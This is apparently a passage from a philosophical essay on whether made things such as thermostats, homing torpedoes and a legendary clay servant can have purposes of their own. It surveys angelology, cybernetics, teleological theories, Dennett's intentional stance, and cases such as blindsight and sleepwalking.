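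The rule only limits how many missions such an angel has. It doesn't imply that the angel is nothing more than its task, or that it couldn't refuse one. In the same chapter, a rabbi says that angels want to perform their mission. Others ask why beings that move like lightning left Abraham around midday and reached Sodom only in the evening. They answer that these were angels of mercy, who took their time in case God found some merit in the city.

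God later expels the angels from their stations for 138 years. One rabbi thinks this was for revealing God's secret, and another thinks it was for boasting that they themselves were destroying the city. It would be odd to punish them for either if they couldn't have kept quiet.

The rabbis also disagreed about the angels' assignments. In the Talmud's version of the visit, which appears in Sefaria's *For God's Sake, You Had One Job*, Michael both brings Abraham's wife Sarah her news and goes to save Lot. The Jerusalem Post's *Don't give up on humanity* recounts another passage in Genesis Rabbah, in which the angels are divided over whether God should create human beings. In Moses ha-Darshan's *Greater Midrash on Genesis*, two angels go down to earth to see if they can behave better than humans, a test that would be pointless if angels could only obey.

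The angels who guard the fire of hell in Qur'an 66:6 are stern and severe, do not disobey God and do what he commands. People who think angels have no choice often cite this verse, but a being that never disobeys may still be capable of disobeying. In Qur'an 2:30, the angels question one of God's decisions, asking why he would put someone on earth who will cause corruption and shed blood.

The twelfth-century philosopher Maimonides argues that some angels choose. In chapter II:7 of his *Guide of the Perplexed* (online at CCEL as *The Homonymity of the term "Angel"*), he uses "angel" for anything that carries out a divine command. This includes the elements, which act by the laws of nature and aren't conscious of what they do. A flame can therefore be an angel, though it has a mission only in the sense that God has a use for it. The heavenly spheres and the intellects that govern them are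 also angels, but they are conscious of their actions and have free will within their own domain, as people do within theirs, except that they always do good.

The word "conscious" comes from Michael Friedländer's translation of Maimonides. *The Moral Consciousness of Angels and of Men* quotes Shlomo Pines's translation, in which these angels instead "apprehend their acts". Maimonides may therefore mean that they know what they are doing, which is closer to access consciousness than to felt experience.

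He cites the angel who rescues Lot as evidence of choice. The angel tells Lot that he cannot do anything until Lot is safe, but also agrees to Lot's request to spare the small town of Zoar. Later commentators disagreed about how much freedom angels have in such cases. David Kimhi thought God lets them change their instructions if that would fulfil the mission better, but Nahmanides did not.

Maimonides also contradicts himself. In his Fifth Principle of Faith he denies that angels have any control or choice over their actions, but in the *Guide* he grants them choice. The scholar Alfred Ivry finds that choice "unintelligible" if they have no potential to choose badly. Yehuda Even-Shmuel, an earlier modern commentator on the *Guide*, had raised a similar question and answered it by distinguishing two kinds of choice. In his view, people choose between alternatives as new situations come up,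 while these angels see what is good and gladly consent to it. The medieval theologian Anselm had similarly denied that freedom requires the ability to do wrong, since God would then not be free.

An angel as Even-Shmuel describes it is the source of its actions but cannot choose otherwise, so it has free will in only one of the two traditional senses. But Ivry's objection may be too strict. A cook who would never poison anybody can still choose between soup and stew. Likewise, if the angel could have either spared Zoar or found Lot another refuge, and both would have been good, it had a choice without any potential for evil.

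### Obedience, understanding and choice

Obedience, understanding and choice are separable in these texts. The bellows obey without any sign of understanding, and the golden attendants understand and may need no orders. Simon's boy understands but has no choice about serving, while Maimonides' higher angels understand their missions and consent to them. None of the texts clearly describes a being that chooses without understanding anything, which fits List's view that free will requires intentional agency. But this is a small selection, and such a being may well appear in another story.

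Feeling gets much less attention. Eucrates chops the pestle in half without wondering whether it feels pain, and Lucian doesn't say that it can't. Only Maimonides says outright that something carries out a command without being conscious of it, and he is writing about forces of nature, which do not adjust what they do to reach a goal.

Stories like these show what people could imagine, which is weak evidence of what is possible. Lucian's own narrator doesn't believe any of the stories he hears at the party. A storyteller can send a pestle to buy provisions without working out how it recognises a market stall or counts the change. Until somebody works that out, the story gives us no reason to think that a thing could shop without understanding what it was doing.

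## When a made thing has a purpose of its own

Engineers can explain how a homing torpedo finds a ship. One kind detects the sound of the ship's propellers, compares the sound's direction with its own heading, and moves its rudder until the two match. People who agree on this explanation can still disagree about whether the torpedo has a purpose, and whether that purpose belongs to the torpedo or only to the navy that fired it.

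A derived purpose is one a thing has only because a maker or user gave it, such as a hammer's purpose of driving nails. A thing's own purpose does not depend on what its maker or user wants. To decide which made things have their own purpose, we first need to know what a purpose is. Philosophers and scientists have tried to explain purpose by a thing's feedback, its history, how it maintains itself, and how observers can predict its behavior.

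### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to define purpose without looking inside the thing that has it. The paper grew out of war work. Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device that forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, recounts. The three authors consider only a thing's input, meaning any outside event that changes it, and its output, meaning any change it makes in its surroundings. They then sort behaviour by a series of divisions:

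- Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and *passive* otherwise. A soaring bird is passive in this sense, because it controls energy that stays outside it.
- Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, and *random* if not. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.
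- Purposeful behaviour is *feedback* behaviour if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A frog's strike at a fly is too fast for this, since the frog gets no report from the fly once it has started to move.
- Feedback behaviour is *predictive* if the object heads for where its target is going to be. A cat does this with a running mouse, whereas an amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to.

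The feedback has to be negative, which means the object's remaining distance from its goal controls what it does next. A machine chasing a moving light may still swing too far, correct too hard and swing wider each time until it misses. The paper describes the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand shakes more and more as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

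Not every machine has a purpose in this sense. A clockmaker designs a clock for a purpose, but the clock's movement isn't directed toward a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose or fire it at random. But a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that pursuing a goal is part of how it runs, regardless of who chose the goal.

The paper doesn't mention thermostats, and its classification fits them imperfectly. The gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the switch, which is negative feedback. But the boiler supplies the heat, so the thermostat alone is passive, like the soaring bird. A thermostat with a boiler and a full tank of oil is active and purposeful. Whether we find a purpose therefore depends on how much of the heating system we count as the object.

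The clay servant that flooded the yard is only partly purposeful. It uses feedback on each walk to the well, seeing where it is going and correcting its route. But it gets no information about the water level, and its fetching as a whole has no final condition. In that respect it is more like a clock than a torpedo. The bell at the rim would provide the missing information, and a servant that stopped when it rang would have a full barrel as its goal.

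Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the definitions one by one. The 1943 paper defines behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. By that definition, Taylor notes, a static object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The paper never defines "correlation", he adds, and he takes it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. If so, a boiler that explodes and lands against a wall has reached a final condition of the required kind, under its own energy. It fails to count as seeking the wall only because it receives no signal from it.

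Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science* (1950) with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their 1943 paper. In that paper, they had conceded that their definition of purpose was vague, but kept the concept because they thought it useful. Stray cases such as the static object only slightly weaken a definition offered on those terms.

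A more serious difficulty from the same debate is that one can search for something that is not there. Suppose the woman who made the servant hunts through her shed for a second bucket, which a neighbour took last week. She is clearly looking for it, but the shed contains no bucket that she could reach a correlation with or receive signals from. A torpedo circling in an empty sea is in the same position.

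One could answer that the torpedo would turn if a ship appeared, and that the woman would stop if she saw the bucket. This seems right, but it is true because of something inside them, such as a circuit or a memory of the bucket, and Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately left such things out. So the feedback account can probably handle missing objects, but only if it stops trying to define purpose from input and output alone.

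### History

The philosopher Larry Wright looked for purpose in the explanation of why the behaviour happens. On his formula, a thing does B for the sake of G if:

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G.

On Wright's view, a cat stalks for the sake of catching mice if stalking tends to catch mice and the cat stalks because of this. The view is meant to solve an old problem about purposes, which is that a goal lies in the future and so cannot cause the behaviour that leads to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this was the main reason teleology, or explanation by purposes, had lost credibility. For Wright, catching the mouse doesn't have to cause the stalking, because stalking already tends to catch mice when the cat sets off, and this remains true even if the mouse escapes.

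In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith credits Wright's 1973 article of the same name with decisively reorienting the debate about what things are for. He describes much of the later literature as a refinement of Wright's original idea. Ruth Millikan's version, one of the best known, replaces Wright's general "because" with a history of selection. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped it, and that helps explain why hearts still exist.

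The thermostat satisfies Wright's formula. Switching on the boiler tends to warm the room, and the thermostat switches it on because of that tendency, since otherwise nobody would have wired it that way. The same is true of the torpedo's turns. In both cases, though, the tendency explains the behavior through a designer's intentions, so what satisfies the formula looks like a derived purpose. Millikan's version can also cover designs that engineers copied because earlier ones worked.

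The history account can describe the flood as a failure, which the feedback account cannot. Pouring water into barrels tends to fill them, and the servant pours because the woman knew this and gave the order. On the history account, it therefore pours for the sake of a full barrel, even on the thirty-first trip, when pouring no longer helps. On the feedback account, the servant never had that goal, so it could not have failed to reach it.

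If this is the first clay servant anyone has made, it has no ancestors whose success could explain it, so its function must come from the woman's intention, as Millikan allows. Suppose a landslide happens to form a clay figure identical to the servant in every particle, and the figure sets off for the well. Because it has neither a maker nor a history of selection, its walking has no function on Millikan's account, although nobody watching the two figures could tell them apart. Some readers will take this as a refutation. A defender can reply that history often matters to what a thing is, since a perfect copy of a banknote is not money if the ink fell there by accident.

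*Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* argues that Wright's formula cannot account for behaviour directed toward impossible goals. People spent centuries trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, which turned out to be impossible. Nothing they drew tended to produce such a square, yet producing one was their goal. The paper also argues that the formula doesn't remove the threat of reverse causation for nonhuman behaviour.

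The obvious fix is to say that the geometer draws because he *believes* it will help, and this works for geometers. But if every goal-directed thing must have beliefs, the account becomes one of intentional action, and it is no longer clear that a thermostat satisfies it.

### Self-maintenance

When the boiler breaks down, the family shivers and the thermostat is none the worse. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, make a difference of this sort central to their theory. They start from the idea that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they draw three conditions:

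- *Individuality*: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A living cell makes and repairs its own membrane, whereas gas in a container has only the boundary that the container gives it.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the source of the warming.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates what it does by a norm of its own, so that it can succeed or fail. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body, but they do not respond to any such norm.

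A bacterium that swims toward food meets all three conditions. The kitten fails the asymmetry condition while its mother warms it, and the tremors fail the normativity condition, so neither is a case of agency.

Asymmetry turns out to be hard to define. It cannot be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is doing something even though the wind carries it. (Rosenblueth and colleagues would class the glide as passive.) Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either, since someone diving into the sea and someone falling off a cliff move in nearly the same way for most of the drop. Barandiaran and colleagues propose this instead:

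dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)
dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)
Δp = H_T(S), where p is a part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which each affects the other. The equations for S and E are symmetrical, because the system and the environment change each other. The equation for p introduces an asymmetry, because in it the system itself changes some of the conditions during a period T. Unlike the person who falls, the diver does this, by jumping from solid ground into free fall.

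In the full definition, the norms come from the system's *viability conditions*, the conditions under which it can continue to exist. A cell is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down in isolation. If the network stops working, it ceases to exist. So keeping the network working is something the cell ought to do for its own sake, whatever an observer thinks of it.

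The thermostat does not meet the individuality criterion, because people decide that the box, wires and boiler make one system. Barandiaran and colleagues quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who argued that an artefact, unlike an organism, gets its identity from the people who recognise it. The thermostat also does not meet the normativity criterion, because its norm of 65 degrees comes from the householder.

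The torpedo is an even clearer example of the problem. It destroys itself when it hits the ship, so its goal can hardly come from what it needs to survive. The clay servant has the same problem. It goes on pouring even if its legs soften in the flood, and nothing in the story suggests that it repairs itself. A servant that patched its legs with fresh clay, and put down the bucket when the water threatened them, would come much closer to having a purpose of its own.

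Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, so their paper is less strict than the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary of it, which rules out anything that doesn't metabolise. The network could consist of chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and they think robots whose behaviour sustains its own organisation might qualify. They rule out systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function somebody else has fixed. A norm that originates outside can still count if the individual adopts it, as people do with social norms.

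If norms arise only from survival, the account has difficulty explaining a hunger striker, who acts on purpose and against her own viability. Allowing habits and social identity to generate norms as well solves that problem, but this flexibility makes it less clear what a machine would have to do to have a purpose of its own. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* finds a problematic ambiguity in this school's concepts of value and normativity. One can also accept that a bacterium will die unless it swims toward food without accepting that it *ought* to swim there. The account needs a further argument to explain why this chemical fact gives the bacterium a goal.

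### Interpretation

Daniel Dennett asked what we do when we predict something's behaviour, an approach he had set out in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, described three strategies. From the *physical stance*, we work out what a thing will do from its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we ignore the material and assume that the thing will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent, and goes like this:

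1. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
2. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
3. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

We normally take a thing to believe the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. A false belief needs a special explanation, made up mostly of true beliefs. Suppose a ship's crew tows a noisemaker to draw off the torpedo. Someone who knows nothing about the torpedo's circuits can predict that it will "think" the noisemaker is a ship, because it has correctly detected a sound like a ship's propellers.

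Dennett means this literally. He holds that any system whose behaviour we can predict "reliably and voluminously" in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. He applies the strategy to people, clams and chess computers, and says that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

The clay servant is harder to interpret than its simple job suggests. Dennett tells us to attribute basic desires such as survival and comfort by default, and these predict that the servant will leave the flood, but it stays. To predict this, we have to assume that it is interested in nothing except water in the barrel, which makes it look less like a rational agent and more like a pump.

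People often object that this makes purpose depend on the observer. Someone who understood every wire in the torpedo could predict it without mentioning desires, and would apparently have no reason to say that it had any. Dennett answers that beliefs and desires are objective, although we can detect them only by adopting the intentional stance. He compares an Earthling, who predicts people from what they want, with a Martian, who lacks this strategy and predicts them by physics. The Earthling's success would seem miraculous to the Martian. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces the passage, in which Dennett says that patterns in human affairs impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor", despite all sorts of physical variation.

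This is a good answer about people. If the road is closed, a man on his way to dinner takes another road, and if his car breaks down he calls a taxi. These movements have little in common physically, but they are connected by his wanting to get to dinner. The Martian would miss that connection even if all its calculations were correct.

The answer works less well for very simple things. Dennett tells of an electrician who protected a water pump by reasoning that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking a worse one. If one successful prediction were enough, lightning would have purposes. Dennett's requirement that many predictions succeed presumably excludes lightning, but he also uses the thermostat as an example, and there isn't much more to predict about a thermostat than about lightning.

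*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses a stricter test, the "unity condition", using the example of a thermostat. An animal seeks food in many ways, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore shows a unity among them that we would otherwise miss. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* treats this as a matter of degree. A pattern that draws on thousands of mechanisms is a good candidate for wants and thoughts, unlike one that coincides with a single mechanism. A chameleon that catches a fly seems to want the fly, but less so if we learn that one simple mechanism links its tongue movements to how near flies are.

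The thermostat does badly on this test because one switch explains everything it does. The torpedo does a little better if it can search, chase and recover a lost track by different means. The servant's result depends on what is in the clay, which the story leaves out.

### What the accounts require

The table applies each account in its original form, without the unity condition or other repairs.

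| Account | Thermostat | Homing torpedo | Clay servant | Needs consciousness? | Excludes artefacts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | yes, if we include the boiler | yes | on each trip, but not in filling the barrel | no | no |
| History | yes, through its designer | yes, through its designer | yes, through the woman's order | no | no |
| Self-maintenance | no | no | no, as described | no | most of them, but not in principle |
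| Interpretation | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

None of the four accounts, as stated, requires the thing to feel anything, though two of them mention feeling. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that our concept of purpose rests on the awareness of voluntary activity, as when we decide to lift a glass and the right muscles move. But someone may learn what purpose is from her own awareness and then recognise it in a thing that has no awareness, much as she may learn what warmth is from her skin and then measure it with a thermometer. Dennett includes the absence of pain in his list of basic desires, but to predict that an animal will avoid a hot plate, we need only assume that it is trying to.

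The three accounts that accept artefacts leave largely open whose purpose it is. Under them, the torpedo counts as seeking the ship whether the goal is its own or the navy's. Only the self-maintenance account requires the purpose to be the thing's own, and it is the only account whose criteria the thermostat, the torpedo and the servant all fail. This suggests that much of the resistance to artificial purpose comes from doubt that the purpose belongs to the artefact.

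### Goals that come from a maker

That resistance can be set out as an argument:

1. A made thing's goals come from its maker.
2. Goals that come from another are not one's own.
3. So a made thing has no goals of its own.

A purpose that comes from a maker can still guide a made thing's behaviour, so its origin doesn't show that the thing has no goals. A captain trying to avoid a torpedo, for example, has to steer as though it is after him, whoever chose its target.

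The first premise is roughly true of the thermostat, if we count the householder who turns the dial as well as the maker, but it is less certain for made things in general. The man with the knife in the Ben Sira legend acts without orders. Saying that his goal must still have come from his makers, because they made him, stretches "come from" to cover everything a made thing ever does.

The second premise matters more, because the argument depends on it even where the first is plainly true. It is harder to defend for children than for hammers. Imagine a girl whose father makes her learn the violin. At seven she practises only when he is in the room. At forty, long after his death, she still plays every evening and has turned down a better job because it would have left her no time to play. Her goal came from her father, but it now seems to be her own.

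A defender of the premise will say that the daughter made the goal her own by continuing to play the violin when she could have given it up. This may be true, but it means that a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is. On this reply, ownership depends on a capacity to examine a goal and keep or drop it, which has more to do with free will than with having a goal. The reply also fits small children badly. A two-year-old reaching for a biscuit hasn't examined the desire, yet nobody thinks it belongs to someone else.

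The child wants the biscuit largely because ancestors who liked sweet things were better fed and left more descendants. A defender of the premise can say that evolution is not "another" in the relevant sense, since it has no purposes and the desire could belong to nobody but the child. But imagine two people with exactly the same taste for sugar, one of whom evolved while the other was designed by a goddess who wanted people to enjoy fruit. If the premise is right, only the first has a desire of his own, though they eat the same fruit for the same reasons. Few religious believers would accept this. In the Talmud God makes Adam out of dust, and nobody infers that Adam had no aims of his own.

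Evolved desires also show that a goal can differ from the reason we have it. The child wants the biscuit and has no interest in leaving descendants. Similarly, a maker's reason for giving a thing its goal can differ from what the thing is trying to do. The engineer may have designed the torpedo to earn a promotion, but a promotion isn't the torpedo's goal.

Trained animals are a harder case because they involve a second agent with plans of its own. A researcher who wants data rewards a rat with food whenever it presses a lever, and soon the rat presses often to get the food. Psychologists call behaviour that depends on its past consequences *operant* behaviour. *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* holds that calling some operant behaviour goal-directed is consistent with Wright's analysis. Pressing tends to bring food, and the rat presses because pressing has brought food before.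 The rat's own past therefore explains why it presses, whereas the explanation for the thermostat's behaviour depended on what its designer had in mind.

The rat example suggests a better version of the premise. The researcher could train the rat only because it already wanted food, so the new goal of pressing the lever built on an older one. Likewise, the violinist's father could use his child's wish to please him. Perhaps a goal that comes from someone else becomes one's own when it connects with something one already cares about, and a made thing has nothing it already cares about.

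This argument is more plausible than the original, and close to what Barandiaran and colleagues say about norms. But its second half is now a claim about what a particular thing is like, and the fact that the thing was made doesn't establish that claim. The claim seems right about the thermostat and the torpedo, but it is wrong about the golem in Leivick's play, who is lonely and wants company. The story of the clay servant doesn't include enough for us to judge.

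A made thing doesn't have a purpose of its own just because it keeps going against its maker's wishes. The navy may regret firing the torpedo, which will still chase the ship, and the woman's servant keeps going though she would like it to stop. But a bullet also keeps going after the person who fired it has changed his mind, and it has no purpose of its own. On the self-maintenance account, for a thing to have its own goal, failure must also be able to be bad for the thing itself, as it is for a bacterium that swims the wrong way and starves, presumably without feeling hungry.

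## Purposeful behaviour without awareness in people and animals

None of the four accounts of purpose requires feeling, but a definition can leave out something that real behaviour needs. One way to check is to look for people or animals whose behaviour is clearly directed at an outcome but who are unaware of what guides it. Most of the known cases involve damaged or sleeping brains. In people, the main evidence of unawareness is their own report, and researchers disagree about how far to trust it.

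### Huxley's frog and Sergeant F.

The biologist T. H. Huxley collected early cases in *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). A man with a severed spinal cord feels nothing if someone burns his feet, but his legs still draw up when someone tickles his soles. Huxley assumes that a frog with a severed cord is equally numb below the cut. If an experimenter puts a little acetic acid on the numb part of its side, the frog lifts the nearest foot and rubs the acid off. If the experimenter holds that leg, the frog eventually brings the other one across its body and rubs with that.

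This is purposive behaviour, since the frog adjusts what it does to get the same result. Huxley thinks even a whole, reasoning frog could not do anything more purposive, but he also says this one "is not acting from purpose". He seems to mean that it has no intention and no reason for what it does.

A frog that has lost only its cerebral hemispheres, the front part of the brain, can do more. If it sits on a hand that slowly turns over, it climbs round the edge, keeping its balance, until it sits on the back of the hand. It seems blind, but if someone irritates its skin when a book stands between it and the light, it jumps to one side of the book. But it never acts unless something prompts it. It swallows food placed in its mouth, but would starve rather than feed itself.

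Huxley's human case is Sergeant F., a French soldier who was studied by a Dr Mesnet after his skull was fractured in battle. For four years he had spells that lasted fifteen to thirty hours and came two to four weeks apart. During a spell he walked about, smoked, dressed and went to bed at the usual time, but he didn't react to pins or electric shocks, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Once he wrote to his general, recommending himself for a medal. Mesnet kept pulling away the top sheet of paper, and F. kept writing on the next, until the fifth sheet held nothing but his signature. He then went through the motions of rereading the letter and made corrections on the blank page where the words would have been.

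It is hard to describe this without saying that F. wanted a medal. Huxley admits that nobody can prove whether F. felt anything. He thinks the frog does much to justify assuming that F. was an insensible machine, but this argument is nearly circular. Huxley believes that the frog without hemispheres is unconscious largely because injuries to the front of the brain abolish consciousness in people. He then uses the frog to interpret a man whose hemispheres were injured but still there. During another spell F. shouted a comrade's name, lay down behind a tree and aimed an imaginary rifle, as a man might if he were dreaming of a skirmish.

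Huxley thought that intact animals, including frogs, are conscious, but that their consciousness affects their behaviour no more than a steam whistle affects a locomotive, because a frog walks, hops and swims just as well without it. But the frog also starves next to its food after the operation, so some of its behaviour did get worse. The operation may have removed both its feelings and the machinery for feeding, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two the frog needed in order to eat.

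### Seeing without saying so

Block's example of patients with damage to the primary visual cortex is based on blindsight, which is better studied. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz's first patient, DB, said he saw nothing in the left half of his visual field. In work published in 1974, Weiskrantz and colleagues made him guess what was there, and he could tell apart lines at different angles, and X's from O's. Another patient, GY, lost most of his primary visual cortex on one side in a traffic accident at the age of eight. In some conditions he guesses the direction of a moving stimulus almost perfectly.

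Patient TN is more relevant, because a guess in a laboratory isn't much of an action. When he was 52, two strokes, 36 days apart, destroyed the visual cortex on both sides of his brain. In a test described in *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input*, he could not report any of the small white circles that appeared at 64 positions in front of him. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported that he had walked without his stick down a corridor strewn with boxes and other obstacles and bumped into nothing. *Unconscious knowledge* describes this kind of navigation as more interesting than correct guesses, because no observer forces the patient to choose.

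TN's detours resemble the clay servant's walk round the handcart, but they were only part of a larger action, and he presumably knew he was walking down a corridor and meant to. His ability to avoid obstacles also seems to be of limited use to him. *Neural correlates of body and face perception following bilateral destruction* reports that seven and a half years after his strokes he still behaved as a blind person, tracking obstacles with a stick and needing someone to guide him.

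Weiskrantz removed the primary visual cortex of a monkey called Helen, and a year later she seemed completely blind. His student Nicholas Humphrey recalls in *Phenomenal consciousness* that he sat and played with her, offering treats, and within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later she could run around an arena full of obstacles, picking up peanuts, but she could not say whether she was aware of seeing them.

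### Is blindsight just bad sight?

The philosopher Ian Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), argues that the patients do consciously see, but so poorly and strangely that they don't call it seeing. His argument uses signal detection theory, which describes a perceiver with two numbers:

- *Sensitivity* (*d′*) is the distance between the average signal when a stimulus is there and the average when it is not, in units of the noise's standard deviation.
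- The *criterion* (*c*) measures how strong a signal has to be before the person says yes. It is zero for an unbiased person and higher for someone reluctant to say yes.

Someone with a high criterion will keep denying that anything is there, even though they guess well about it. GY fits this description. His criterion was about 2 when he had to say whether a stimulus had appeared, but about 0 when he had to say which of two intervals contained it and could not answer "no".

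GY's sensitivity is harder to explain. In theory, it should be √2 times higher in the two-interval task than in the yes-or-no task. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found this ratio for moving stimuli in GY's blind field, but with static ones his two-interval sensitivity was higher than the ratio predicts. He therefore seemed to have information for guessing that he couldn't use for detecting. Phillips favours Azzopardi and Cowey's later suggestion that GY's criterion may vary from trial to trial, which would make his yes-or-no sensitivity look lower than it is.

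Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, ask why GY's criterion should be unstable only for static stimuli. They suggest that he cannot hold it steady because he has no conscious experience of the feature he is judging. They also cite an experiment that used weaker stimuli in GY's good field, so that he did equally well in both fields. He reported awareness in 43% of trials in the good field and in 3% in the blind one. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-field answers, which makes general caution an unlikely explanation, but his bets tracked his accuracy less well there. Phillips can reply that equal scores don't imply equal experiences, since someone who is colour-blind can tell from a traffic light's position that it means stop.

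Whether a patient seems to have blindsight also depends on how the question is worded. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) tested a patient called GR, who showed the usual signs of blindsight when she could only say whether she had seen something. When she could also report weak or unclear experiences, her accuracy varied with her reported awareness. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* says that blindsight seems to disappear in studies with such graded scales, though it doesn't deny that blindsight is possible. But Michel and Lau point to a patient who claimed awareness on more than half of the trials while performing at chance in four tasks out of five. A vague sense that something has appeared also can't explain how someone can tell which way a line is tilted.

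The most recent of these studies, *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing* (Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues, 2025), tested eight people with this type of blindness. All eight reported noticing something in the blind field at least occasionally, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One of them sensed movement but had "no vision". The researchers also measured pupil size, blinking and tiny eye movements, which matched most patients' reports. One patient's eyes responded even though the patient rarely reported anything, which could mean unacknowledged experience or processing without experience. The study doesn't refute blindsight, because the researchers told participants to press a key when they perceived a target and did not make them guess when they perceived nothing.

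Schwitzgebel, in *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?* (2026), thinks Michel and Lau are too quick to use blindsight to separate consciousness from signal strength. If consciousness and signal strength are related as height is to bone length, holding one fixed while studying the other makes no sense.

Both sides accept that patients can use far more visual information than they report. Michel and Lau also accept that some patients are aware of some stimuli. The two sides still disagree about whether any faint experience explains the good performance.

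One experiment casts doubt on blindsight as an example of purposeful action without awareness. Persaud and Cowey asked GY, a blindsight patient, to name the place where a pattern had *not* appeared. When the stimuli in his blind field were strong, he named the place where the pattern had appeared 62% of the time, almost as often as when asked to name that place (64%). Persaud and Cowey concluded that the information was unconscious, since otherwise he would have used it correctly. Phillips replies that GY may have decided to answer as before unless he saw the pattern, and he rarely counted himself as seeing anything. On either reading, the information made GY more likely to give the answer he was trying to avoid.

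### Posting a card

Carbon monoxide poisoning left patient DF able to see colours and textures but barely able to recognise shapes. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues tested her with a slot they could rotate. She did badly when she had to turn a card to match the slot's angle from a distance, but when she had to post the card through the slot, she turned it correctly as her hand moved forward. Goodale and Milner concluded that the brain has one visual pathway for recognising things and another for guiding action, and that only the first was badly damaged in DF.

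Phillips, in *Postdiction and the Speed of Consciousness*, warns against treating this as settled. He cites a 2012 study in which Thomas Schenk reported that DF's advantage in grasping objects disappeared when she could not feel them. She may have been using touch to correct her aim from one attempt to the next. Robert Whitwell, Goodale and colleagues replied in 2014 that even when the object she touched was always the same size, her grip still matched the width of the object she saw. This exchange was about grasping, so it bears only indirectly on the card.

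Even on Goodale and Milner's interpretation, DF was unaware only of the slot's angle, which she couldn't report. She knew there was a slot in front of her and wanted to put the card through it. On the standard account of action, she posted the card intentionally, for a reason she could have given.

### A sleepwalker in court

Sleepwalking seems to remove the conscious intention as well. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Parks* (1992) concerns Kenneth Parks, who drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents one night in May 1987. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and badly injured his father-in-law, though he had been on excellent terms with both. He then drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people.

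Parks's defence was automatism, which means roughly that his body moved without his acting voluntarily. Five doctors testified for him, and the prosecution called no expert to contradict them. They said that a sleepwalker can neither plan nor intend. One explained that during sleepwalking the cortex is effectively in a coma, while older, deeper parts of the brain still control movement. The jury acquitted Parks, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal.

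The drive must have been purposive in the modest sense, since driving 23 kilometres by road requires steering. This is compatible with the court's view that Parks did not act voluntarily, because behaviour can be guided without being intended. The purpose of the attack is less clear, since nothing in the evidence suggests what outcome it could have been directed at.

The verdict is weak evidence that Parks felt nothing. Nobody recorded his brain activity that night, so the doctors had to reconstruct his condition afterwards. The prosecution also had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had acted voluntarily, and the acquittal means only that it failed. In an English case, a man named Burgess hit a friend with a video recorder, apparently while asleep. The doctors in that case gave different evidence, and he was found not guilty by reason of insanity. In *R. v. Parks*, Spitz and Grant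 (1993) consider the Canadian case more striking for its facts than for its effect on the law.

Sleepwalkers may also have experiences, such as dreams, that they forget by morning. For a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, Jacinthe Cataldi and colleagues interviewed people immediately after sleepwalking and similar episodes, and most of the time they reported an experience.

### Goals set off by words

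The psychologist John Bargh claimed that people without brain damage also pursue goals they are not aware of having. In a 2001 paper by Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues, students searched a grid for a list of hidden words. Some students' lists included words such as "strive" and "succeed", while the others' lists had neutral words. The first group found more words in the puzzles that followed. In a later experiment, students heard an instruction over an intercom to stop working. More than half of those who had seen the achievement words carried on, compared with about a fifth of the rest. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the words had activated a goal, which made the students persist as a consciously chosen goal would.

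Christine Harris and colleagues published two attempts to replicate the puzzle results in 2013. In the first, with 98 participants, the achievement words had no effect, and the averages differed slightly in the opposite direction from the original result. The second, with 66 participants, added a five-minute delay that was supposed to strengthen the effect, but there was still none.

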